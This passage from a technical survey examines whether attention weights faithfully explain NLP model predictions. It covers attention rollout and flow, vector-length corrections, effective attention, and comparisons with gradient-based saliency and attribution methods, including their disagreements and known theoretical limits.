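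Both assumptions are doubtful. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", one model could rely on the first word and another on the second. Both would call the review negative, but their heatmaps should differ. Training another model with different attention weights therefore proves that accurate models can have different heatmaps, but it doesn't show whether the original heatmap was faithful to the original model.

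### Changing attention alone

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argued from the philosophy of science that attention can't provide a causal explanation at all. They used James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a cause explains an effect if changing the cause would change the effect. The change has to be surgical, meaning it leaves other relevant causes as they were. Suppose A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. To find the direct effect of A on C, an experimenter has to change A while holding B constant.

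Grimsley and colleagues argued that no one can do this with attention, because it is one part of a large system and its input comes from a long series of earlier calculations. They concluded that attention is not explanation "by definition", a stronger claim than Jain and Wallace made.

The argument fails for the classifiers in this dispute. Their computation runs in one direction, from the words to the hidden states, then to the weights, the weighted average and the output. Overwriting the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, therefore leaves every hidden state unchanged. The only real restriction is that the weights must sum to 1, so changing one requires changing at least one other.

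Grimsley and colleagues give another diagram, in which D affects H only through intermediate variables. They reason that an experimenter can't hold those variables constant and still see a change in H. But a light switch also works through an intermediate variable, the current, and nobody needs to hold the current constant to show that the switch turns on the light. Likewise, a test of the attention weights has to let the weighted average change with them.

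Interventions on attention therefore support causal statements. In the three-token example, removing the full stop's weight lowered the output. The weight alone does not determine the size or direction of that effect, because both also depend on the values. So Grimsley and colleagues are right in their narrower claim that attention weights "alone" cannot serve as causal explanations, but the reason is that the weights leave out the values, not that intervention is impossible.

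The objection to swapped weights still applies here, since an intervention can combine weights and hidden states in a way the model never would by itself. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* treats systematic changes to a model's components as the way to isolate causes. It focuses on interchange interventions, which replace a component's value with the value it takes on a different input. The model computes the replacement value in normal use, but the combination with the rest of the network may still be new.

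### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that the dispute could end while researchers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation leaves out part of what the model does, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. The answer could vary by model and task, so attention might be adequate for film reviews but not for answering questions. It could also vary by input, so a user might trust the explanation of one prediction without trusting the method in general.

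They left others to develop the measures. The 2019 results fit a graded view better than they fit either paper's title, since the effect of changing attention varied greatly between tasks, and even between patients with and without diabetes in a single dataset. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer".

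## Why one weight per token breaks down in transformers (2020–2021)

Most of the evidence in the 2019 dispute came from classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. A transformer has no recurrent network, so each attention weight in its bottom layer applies to the embedding of a single token, which makes those weights easier to interpret. But every higher layer receives vectors that already combine several tokens, so a weight on position 5 there reflects more than the fifth token.

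Another problem affects every layer, including the bottom one. The vectors that attention adds up differ in length, so a long vector with a small weight can contribute more to the result than a short vector with a large weight. In 2020 and 2021, researchers measured the effects of mixing and vector length and proposed ways to correct attention weights for both.

### How much of a word stays at its position

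Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, a 12-layer encoder from Google that learned to fill in missing words. For the vector eⱼ at position j in a given layer, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in the embedding xᵢ of each input token, as a share of its response to all of them:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

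They call this share a contribution, although it is based on a gradient norm, which measures sensitivity. Across 408 texts, the word at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Most of the rest came from nearby words, though distant words mattered more in the upper layers.

A share of 10.7% is large, since an equal share in a text of 50 tokens would be 2%. In the last two layers, the word at a vector's own position was still the largest single influence on it at about 70% of positions. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original embedding from the last layer's vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text, which was the right token 93% of the time. A heatmap that labels a top-layer vector with the word at its position therefore usually shows a word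 that is still represented in the vector, but it leaves out most of what influenced the vector.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back through the layers to the input tokens. They began with the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to the output of its attention step. If V is the matrix of vectors entering a layer and W is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, the result is approximately

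V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so they divided by 2:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

They read each entry of A as the proportion of one position's new vector that comes from another position's old vector. To get from a position in layer 2 to an input token, information can pass through any position k in between. The proportion along one path is the product of its two entries, and adding up the paths through every k is exactly what matrix multiplication does. For L layers, attention rollout is

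R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

A case with two tokens and two layers shows how much this can change the picture. Each row below contains the weights of one query position:

W₁ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.9, 0.1]]

W₂ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]]

In the top layer, position 1 gives position 2 a weight of 0.8, so a heatmap of that layer would shade token 2. But in the bottom layer, position 2 gave 0.9 of its own weight to token 1. Averaging each matrix with the identity gives

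A₁ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.45, 0.55]]

A₂ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]]

At position 1, rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 and token 2 a score of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.37, which reverses their order. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ without the residual connection favours token 1 even more, by 0.82 to 0.18, so the residual connection does not cause the reversal.

### Attention flow

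Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each entry of A as the capacity of a pipe. It computes the largest amount that could run from a position in an upper layer to one input token without exceeding any capacity. The narrowest pipe on a path limits what the path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the entries along it.

In the two-token case, the path from position 1 to token 1 through middle position 1 can carry 0.6, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.75. The path through middle position 2 can carry 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.45. Token 1 therefore has a flow of 1.0. The same calculation gives token 2 a flow of 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. The two flows add up to more than 1 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available. In larger networks, paths can share a connection, so finding the maximum flow takes an algorithm rather than a simple sum.

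Flow tends to give similar scores to several heavily attended tokens, while rollout makes sharper distinctions. Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation needed for rollout by 4 and for flow by 16.

### How well they agree with deletion and gradients

To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The task has a known solution. For example, after "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model made its prediction from the top-layer vector of a special classification token added to the input, and was right 96% of the time.

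The deletion score for each word is the change in the probability of the correct answer when that word is replaced with a placeholder. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each attention-based score and the deletion or gradient score, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention and deletion | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
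| Rollout and deletion | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow and deletion | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention and gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout and gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Flow and gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow correlate with deletion scores far more strongly than raw attention does. The first layer's raw weights do almost as well as rollout and flow, with a correlation of 0.69. Since the first layer attends to unmixed embeddings, this supports the idea that mixing makes the raw weights less reliable in higher layers. It also means that rollout gained little over the first layer's raw weights on this task.

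The improvement nearly vanished in a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, the last layer's average correlation with gradients over 100 sentences was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three correlations are too weak to show what the gradients would, and the differences between them are too small to matter, given a standard deviation of about 0.2.

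In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) later ran a broader test on transformer classifiers. They masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means the model depended more on the tokens the method ranked highest.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | News topics |
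|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention flow, modified | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while the study's version of flow did better on four. Integrated gradients beat both raw attention and flow on all five. Correcting for mixing is therefore not enough to make attention weights a good ranking of importance, and rollout's correction can make the ranking worse.

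In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) tried to use flow to explain why their systems for translating between English and Chinese sometimes dropped a negation, for example by turning a Chinese phrase for "unhappily" into "fortunately". Low flow to the negation word would have suggested that too little information about it had reached the part of the model that writes the translation. Average flow was between 0.70 and 0.91 whether the negation was dropped or translated correctly, and its correlation with the outcome was never above 0.15. Raw attention weights did not predict the error either. Tang and colleagues concluded that the information had arrived but the model had failed to use it. Another possibility is that high flow doesn't show that information has arrived.

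### What rollout leaves out

Abnar and Zuidema warned that they were making "many simplifying assumptions". Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it ignores several things that affect the output:

- **The vectors.** A weight of 0.4 counts the same whether it multiplies a long vector or a short one.
- **Sign and chosen output.** Like raw weights, rollout scores are never negative and are the same for every output.
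- **The feed-forward networks.** These transform every vector between one attention step and the next.
- **Differences between heads.** Averaging gives a head that strongly affects the output the same influence as one that hardly matters.

Flow has the same gaps, and they can mislead. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), Metzger, Siber and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier that gave "John is a good killer" a 0.01 probability of being positive. Adding a smiley raised the probability to 0.59 and changed the predicted class. Yet when they averaged over all heads, "killer" still had the highest flow of any ordinary token and the smiley had little. When they computed flow for each head separately, some heads gave the smiley a flow of 1.0, so averaging had hidden the token that changed the prediction.

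Rollout is also biased toward the first token in models that write text from left to right, because these models block attention to later positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share of a vector that rollout traces to it stays there through all the layers below. Suppose the second position always splits its attention equally between the first two tokens. Rollout averages the attention weights with the identity matrix, so the second position keeps 0.75 of its share in each layer. After 12 layers, rollout assigns only 0.75¹², or about 3%, to token 2 and the other 97% to token 1.

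Abnar and Zuidema advised users to correct for the number of positions that each token can reach. Metzger and colleagues applied such a correction, which gives every token the same attention flow if all the weights are equal. In GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, the first token still had the highest flow regardless of the text. The first token is often an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large attention weight but carries little content. Correcting for position alone cannot remove this effect.

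### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flow has a theoretical advantage over raw attention. They treated the tokens in one layer as players in a game and offered a proof that the flow out of each token is its Shapley value. Shapley values have attractive guarantees, such as equal scores for two tokens that have the same effect in every combination.

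Those guarantees apply only to the payoff that the players share. In SHAP the payoff is the model's output, but in this game it is the total flow through the network of attention weights, so a token's score is its share of the flow, not of the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged that the payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but wrote that it reflects the model's confidence. They gave no evidence for this, and it can't be true of a classifier that reads its answer from a single position. The weights in each row sum to 1, so the total flow out of that position is always 1, however confident the model is.

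The proof also has a gap. It assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, because tokens in the same layer are not connected. Metzger and colleagues pointed out that such tokens can still share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In the two-token case, token 1 alone can receive 1.0 and token 2 alone 0.65, but together they receive 1.0. Token 2 therefore adds 0.65 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.675 and 0.325, which differ from the separate flows of 1.0 and 0.65.

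Another difficulty is that there is often more than one way to achieve the maximum flow, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found. In the same case, token 1 can receive anything from 0.35 to 1.0 of the total of 1.0, and rollout's division of 0.63 and 0.37 is one possibility. A score that depends on which solution the algorithm finds can't be a Shapley value, because Shapley values are unique.

Both teams proposed fixes. Metzger and colleagues computed a separate maximum flow for each token, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht added a term to the optimisation that singles out one solution. Both defined the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of its members' flows. A token then adds the same amount whichever tokens are already present, so its flow is its Shapley value by definition. Metzger and colleagues acknowledged that this correspondence is trivial.

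The same definition would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, including raw attention weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that raw weights can never be Shapley values, but they assumed that the attention paid to a missing token passes to the others. Calling attention flow a Shapley value is therefore not evidence that it is faithful to the model. Masking tests and comparisons with deletion are better evidence because they use the model's output.

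### The length of the vectors

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined whether BERT has tokens that combine a large weight with a value close to zero, as the full stop did in the three-token example.

An attention head computes a weighted sum of value vectors and then multiplies the sum by an output matrix Wₒ. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the head's output at position i is

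yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, Wᵥ and bᵥ turn it into a value vector, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The term that position j adds to the output is the vector αᵢⱼf(xⱼ), and Kobayashi and colleagues used its length as a measure of how much j contributes:

‖αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖

For the three-token example with single-number values, the measure gives 0.8 for "not", 0.6 for "good" and 0.05 for the full stop. These are the absolute values of the contributions with fixed weights. The measure can be computed for several heads together by adding their vectors before taking the length, so vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel.

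Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector length ‖f(x)‖ was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. The tokens with the largest attention weights tended to have short vectors. This matters more than a random spread of 22%, which would only blur the ranking that attention weights give.

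The clearest case is the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Many heads give it very large weights, so it looks like the most important token in a heatmap. Its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that heads that attended to it more tended to give it a shorter vector. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little, as measured by ‖αf(x)‖.

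Kevin Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but placing most of the weight on a token with a very short vector has nearly the same effect. The separator's short vectors support this explanation, which also accounts for an earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator hardly affects BERT's predictions.

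Vector length also varies with how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency in BERT's training data, starting with the most common, and found a correlation of 0.75 between this rank and ‖f(x)‖, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words, which usually add little to a sentence's meaning, mostly through the vectors, and a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show this.

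Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found a similar mismatch in GPT-2, where many value vectors with very small weights were long enough to dominate the sum. A version of GPT-2 they trained with value vectors of equal length performed as well as the original. Training a model this way could remove this source of error, but its attention weights would still apply to vectors that mix information from several tokens.

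### Aligning words in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the length-based measure on a transformer they trained to translate German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight and, separately, the one with the largest ‖αf(x)‖. They scored both sets of choices against human word alignments using the alignment error rate, for which lower is better.

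The model writes one English word at a time and takes the previous word as input, so the attention weights at each step could relate to either the word it receives or the word it writes. When the model has just received "a" and is about to write "student", the lower layers attend mostly to the German "ein" and the upper layers to "Schüler". The table shows results for both choices, averaged over five training runs.

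| Aligned English word | Layers | Error using weights, % | Error using ‖αf(x)‖, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word being written | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The word being written | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just received | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word just received | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Vector lengths improved the alignments in every comparison, partly because a token marking the end of the sentence often received large weights but had a short vector. The best result, 25.0%, falls between those of two standard word-alignment programs, 28.4% and 21.0%.

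Choosing the right English word and the right layer mattered even more, cutting the raw weights' error from 47.7% to 29.8% for the best layer. Bahdanau and colleagues had a single grid to read, but a transformer has many, and most of them are poor alignments. As with Bahdanau's grids, agreement with human judgement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### How much attention changes each vector

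Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to a layer's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this by extending the length-based measure to the residual connection and to layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector. They split each output vector exactly into a part from the token's own position and a part from all other positions, and defined the mixing ratio as

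r = ‖part from other positions‖ / (‖part from other positions‖ + ‖part from own position‖)

The table shows the average ratio in BERT and in RoBERTa, a model of the same design with different training.

| What the calculation includes | BERT, % | RoBERTa, % |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention with vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, residual connection counted as half (rollout) | 48.6 | 47.9 |
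| Attention and residual connection with vector lengths | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Less than a fifth of a new vector comes from other positions, mainly because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than attention produces. Someone reading only the attention weights would conclude that almost all of it does. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, which overstates the mixing in each layer by a factor of more than two. If attention counts for a fifth instead of half in the two-token case, rollout's score for token 1 rises from 0.63 to 0.78.

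No other fixed fraction would be right either, because in BERT the ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens. It was also lower in larger models, at 15% in the largest version of BERT and 37% in the smallest. BERT mixed in more context at masked words, which it has to guess from their surroundings, than at words it can see. The low average may explain why models often work about as well after losing some of their learned attention patterns, as other researchers had found.

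A little mixing in each layer can add up to the strong mixing that Brunner and colleagues found in BERT. If each layer kept 81.2% of a token's own vector, 12 layers would leave about 8%, which is close to their figure of 10.7%. But the results for single layers don't match, because Brunner and colleagues found that a token's own share was only 30.6% after the first layer. They measured sensitivity to small changes, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of actual contributions and left out the feed-forward networks. Like token importance, the amount of mixing in a transformer therefore depends on how it is measured.

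### When different weights give the same output

Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights that kept a prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that for long texts some alternatives leave it exactly unchanged. Let the rows of a matrix T be the vectors that one head adds up, one for each of the n tokens, so that the head's output is AT, where A is its attention matrix. If ÃT = 0 for some matrix Ã, then

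(A + Ã)T = AT

and the head's output is the same with the weights A + Ã. The rest of the model receives identical vectors, so the prediction is the same too.

Such a matrix exists whenever there are more tokens than independent directions in the vectors. Each row of T is computed from a value vector, which has 64 entries in BERT, so at most 64 rows can be independent. In a text of 128 tokens, each query's weights can therefore change in at least 64 independent directions without affecting the output, or at least 63 if the new weights must sum to 1. Softmax weights are never zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps every weight positive. In the three-token example, the value vectors have one entry, which leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction. The alternative weights of about (0.36, 0.64, 0) lie in that direction from the original weights.

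Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it can be worked out from what it produces, and attention weights in long texts are not identifiable. The model still computes one definite set of weights for any given text, so the weights aren't arbitrary. The proof also doesn't show that the alternative weights differ much from the originals, because in some directions the weights can change only slightly before one becomes negative.

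Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof ignores how the weights are computed. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, and the number of dimensions in the keys limits which score matrices it can produce. Some of the alternative weights may therefore be impossible to produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had similarly objected that no part of the model had computed Jain and Wallace's alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, but still not unique in general.

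Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which is the attention matrix A minus its projection onto the directions that leave the output unchanged. In BERT, there were no such directions for texts of up to 64 tokens, so effective and raw attention were identical. For longer texts, their correlation fell as length increased. In effective attention, the large weights on the separator in the middle layers mostly disappeared, as did those on punctuation in the last few layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) checked this on several language-understanding tasks and found that effective attention ignores the separator and punctuation, but not the classification token, and emphasises features relevant to the task.

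Effective attention and ‖αf(x)‖ thus agree about the separator, but they correct the weights differently. ‖αf(x)‖ multiplies each weight by the length of its vector and works on texts of any length. Effective attention removes a component of the weights, and what remains can be hard to interpret. In the three-token example, effective attention is about (0.030, −0.015, −0.001). The full stop correctly gets almost no weight, but multiplying the effective weight of "good" by its value of 2 gives −0.03, even though "good" raised the output by 0.6.

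Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they no longer divide a total among the tokens. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposed a different projection, efficient attention, which is unique and still yields weights that sum to 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead changed the model, making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings and adding the heads' outputs rather than joining them end to end. These changes make the weights identifiable for much longer texts. The redesigned models performed about as well as ordinary transformers on ten text-classification datasets.

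## Whether saliency should replace attention, and whether agreement is a fair test (2020–2024)

Rollout, vector lengths and effective attention are all attempts to make attention weights describe tokens more accurately. In their 2020 position paper, Bastings and Filippova questioned the need for this, since other methods already score tokens, and argued that developers should use those methods instead. Whether this is good advice depends on how well those methods work, and researchers soon found that the methods can disagree with one another as much as with attention.

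### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova noticed that papers on attention as explanation often left out who the explanation was for. They inferred the goal and the user from the way the papers discussed attention, and argued as follows:

1. The goal is to find the input tokens most relevant to one prediction.
2. The user is a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation. Plausibility matters less, because the model may not work the way people expect.
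3. Saliency methods, by which they mean gradient-based scores, LRP and deletion, exist to meet this goal. They typically cover the whole path from the word embeddings to the output.
4. An attention weight covers one point on that path, where the vectors may already mix several tokens.
5. Attention has no practical advantage that makes up for this. A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

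They concluded that, for this goal and this user, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them instead. They pointed to a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods gave better word alignments than attention even in translation, where the attention heatmap began.

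The argument doesn't depend on the correlations reported in 2019, because it compares what the methods compute. Its weak point is the third premise, since a method designed for a purpose may still fail at it. Bastings and Filippova did not endorse a particular saliency method, and they acknowledged that some had produced unreliable or unintuitive results. Lopardo and colleagues later agreed with them after deriving exact formulas, but only for a classifier with a single attention layer.

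Bastings and Filippova also made three concessions. First, attention may be useful for a different user with a different goal. Strout and colleagues had shown in 2019 that people finished a task faster with the help of supervised attention than with random or ordinary attention. Second, studying what attention does inside a model is a legitimate aim, and other researchers had identified distinct functions for some transformer heads. Third, a list of scores, one per token, whether from attention or a saliency method, is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", because it can't show, for example, that "not" matters by reversing "good". They mentioned methods that score pairs of features, and models that first select a passage and then predict from that passage alone.

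### Attention and five newer methods

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison with five newer attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input), and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They used a BiLSTM classifier like Jain and Wallace's and the transformer DistilBERT, for which they used rollout to convert attention into token scores. They trained each model three times per dataset and explained its predictions on 500 texts each time.

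The table gives averages of their Kendall's tau values. The columns for attribution methods leave out two pairs, Grad-SHAP with integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT, because the first method in each pair builds on the second. Those pairs had values between 0.39 and 0.97.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention with attribution methods | BiLSTM, attribution methods with each other | DistilBERT, attention with attribution methods | DistilBERT, attribution methods with each other |
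|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

In DistilBERT, attention agreed with the attribution methods at least as well as those methods agreed with each other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same quantity, but on film-review sentences the tau between them was 0.04, compared with 0.81 in the BiLSTM. So at least one of them probably approximates that quantity poorly in DistilBERT.

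Neely and colleagues recommended that researchers stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods, and gave two further reasons. First, heatmaps that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings. For "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", five of the six methods highlighted "technically", but the average tau between the methods' rankings was 0.01. Second, they doubted that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there is no basis for ranking one above the other.

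Their figures support this recommendation for DistilBERT, but less well for the BiLSTM on film reviews, where the attribution methods largely agreed with each other and attention agreed with none of them. One would expect this pattern if attention were the faulty measure. Jain and Wallace had found a similar pattern when they checked gradients against deletion.

As an alternative, Neely and colleagues suggested trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition. This tests plausibility, and it can favor a wrong explanation. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about documents, then replaced the questions with empty text. The model's answer stayed the same in 64.0% of cases. A heatmap that highlighted the question would look sensible to most people but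 would often be wrong about this model.

### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

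To quantify these concerns, Krishna and colleagues defined measures of agreement between methods. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same rank in both. For an LSTM that classified news by topic, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, while feature agreement reached 0.61 between the gradient and gradient×input.

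Rank agreement is a strict measure. If two methods ranked the same 11 words in the same order, except that one put the other's last word first, every word would have a different rank and the rank agreement would be 0. The low values therefore exaggerate how different two heatmaps would look. Disagreement about signs is more serious. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

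Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, measure sensitivity, while gradient×input and integrated gradients measure contribution. The two groups should therefore differ even when both are accurate. On a table of criminal defendants' records, agreement was strong within each group but poor between them.

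Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A method can be a poor standard for attention if its scores hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers in two ways:

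- **Random parameters.** They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

A method that explains what a network has learned should give very different maps in both tests, and plain gradients did. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. It gave almost the same maps after the parameters were randomized, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without a trained model.

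The signed scores from gradient×input and integrated gradients lost all correlation with the original scores almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but their absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value, so the image can remain visible even when the gradients are noise. Jain and Wallace also used the absolute value of gradient×input, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test text, where the inputs are embeddings rather than pixels.

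Attention weights in a classifier like Jain and Wallace's would fail the first step of the random-parameter test, which randomises the final layer. The network computes the weights before that layer, so randomising it would scramble the ratings without changing any heatmap.

The checks also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the random-parameter results depend on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task controls for this. Chaszczewicz concludes that a method may fail a check because of the network's architecture on one task rather than because the method is generally insensitive to the network's parameters. Passing a check shows that the scores respond to the model, but they may still not be faithful to it.

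### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution scores can't show how the output would respond if a feature changed somewhat, though people often use them for this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its baseline value. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

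A complete method can give a feature the same score in two models even if increasing the feature slightly would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Suppose each model has one feature, x, and outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual value x = 1. Any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But one model could be f(x) = x, which is rising at x = 1, while the other climbs to 1.2 at x = 0.9 and is falling as it passes through 1 at x = 1.

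With more features, linearity lets the same construction work for each of them. If a user tries to tell rising models from falling ones by the attribution alone, then

P(correct | rising) + P(correct | falling) ≤ 1

where each probability is for the least favourable model of its kind. A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the attribution guarantees nothing better. The result holds under these conditions:

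- The family of possible models is rich enough to bend freely away from the input in question. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models do not.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The features vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.
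- The user has no further knowledge that would narrow down the model.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might still work on typical networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

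This result concerns reading a contribution as if it were a sensitivity. It doesn't show that integrated gradients divides up the output wrongly, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't support using attention instead, because attention weights don't satisfy completeness and have no guarantee for this question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This always works in principle but can be slow. In their example, checking whether a model responds to any of ten features took about 20,000 runs.

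### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

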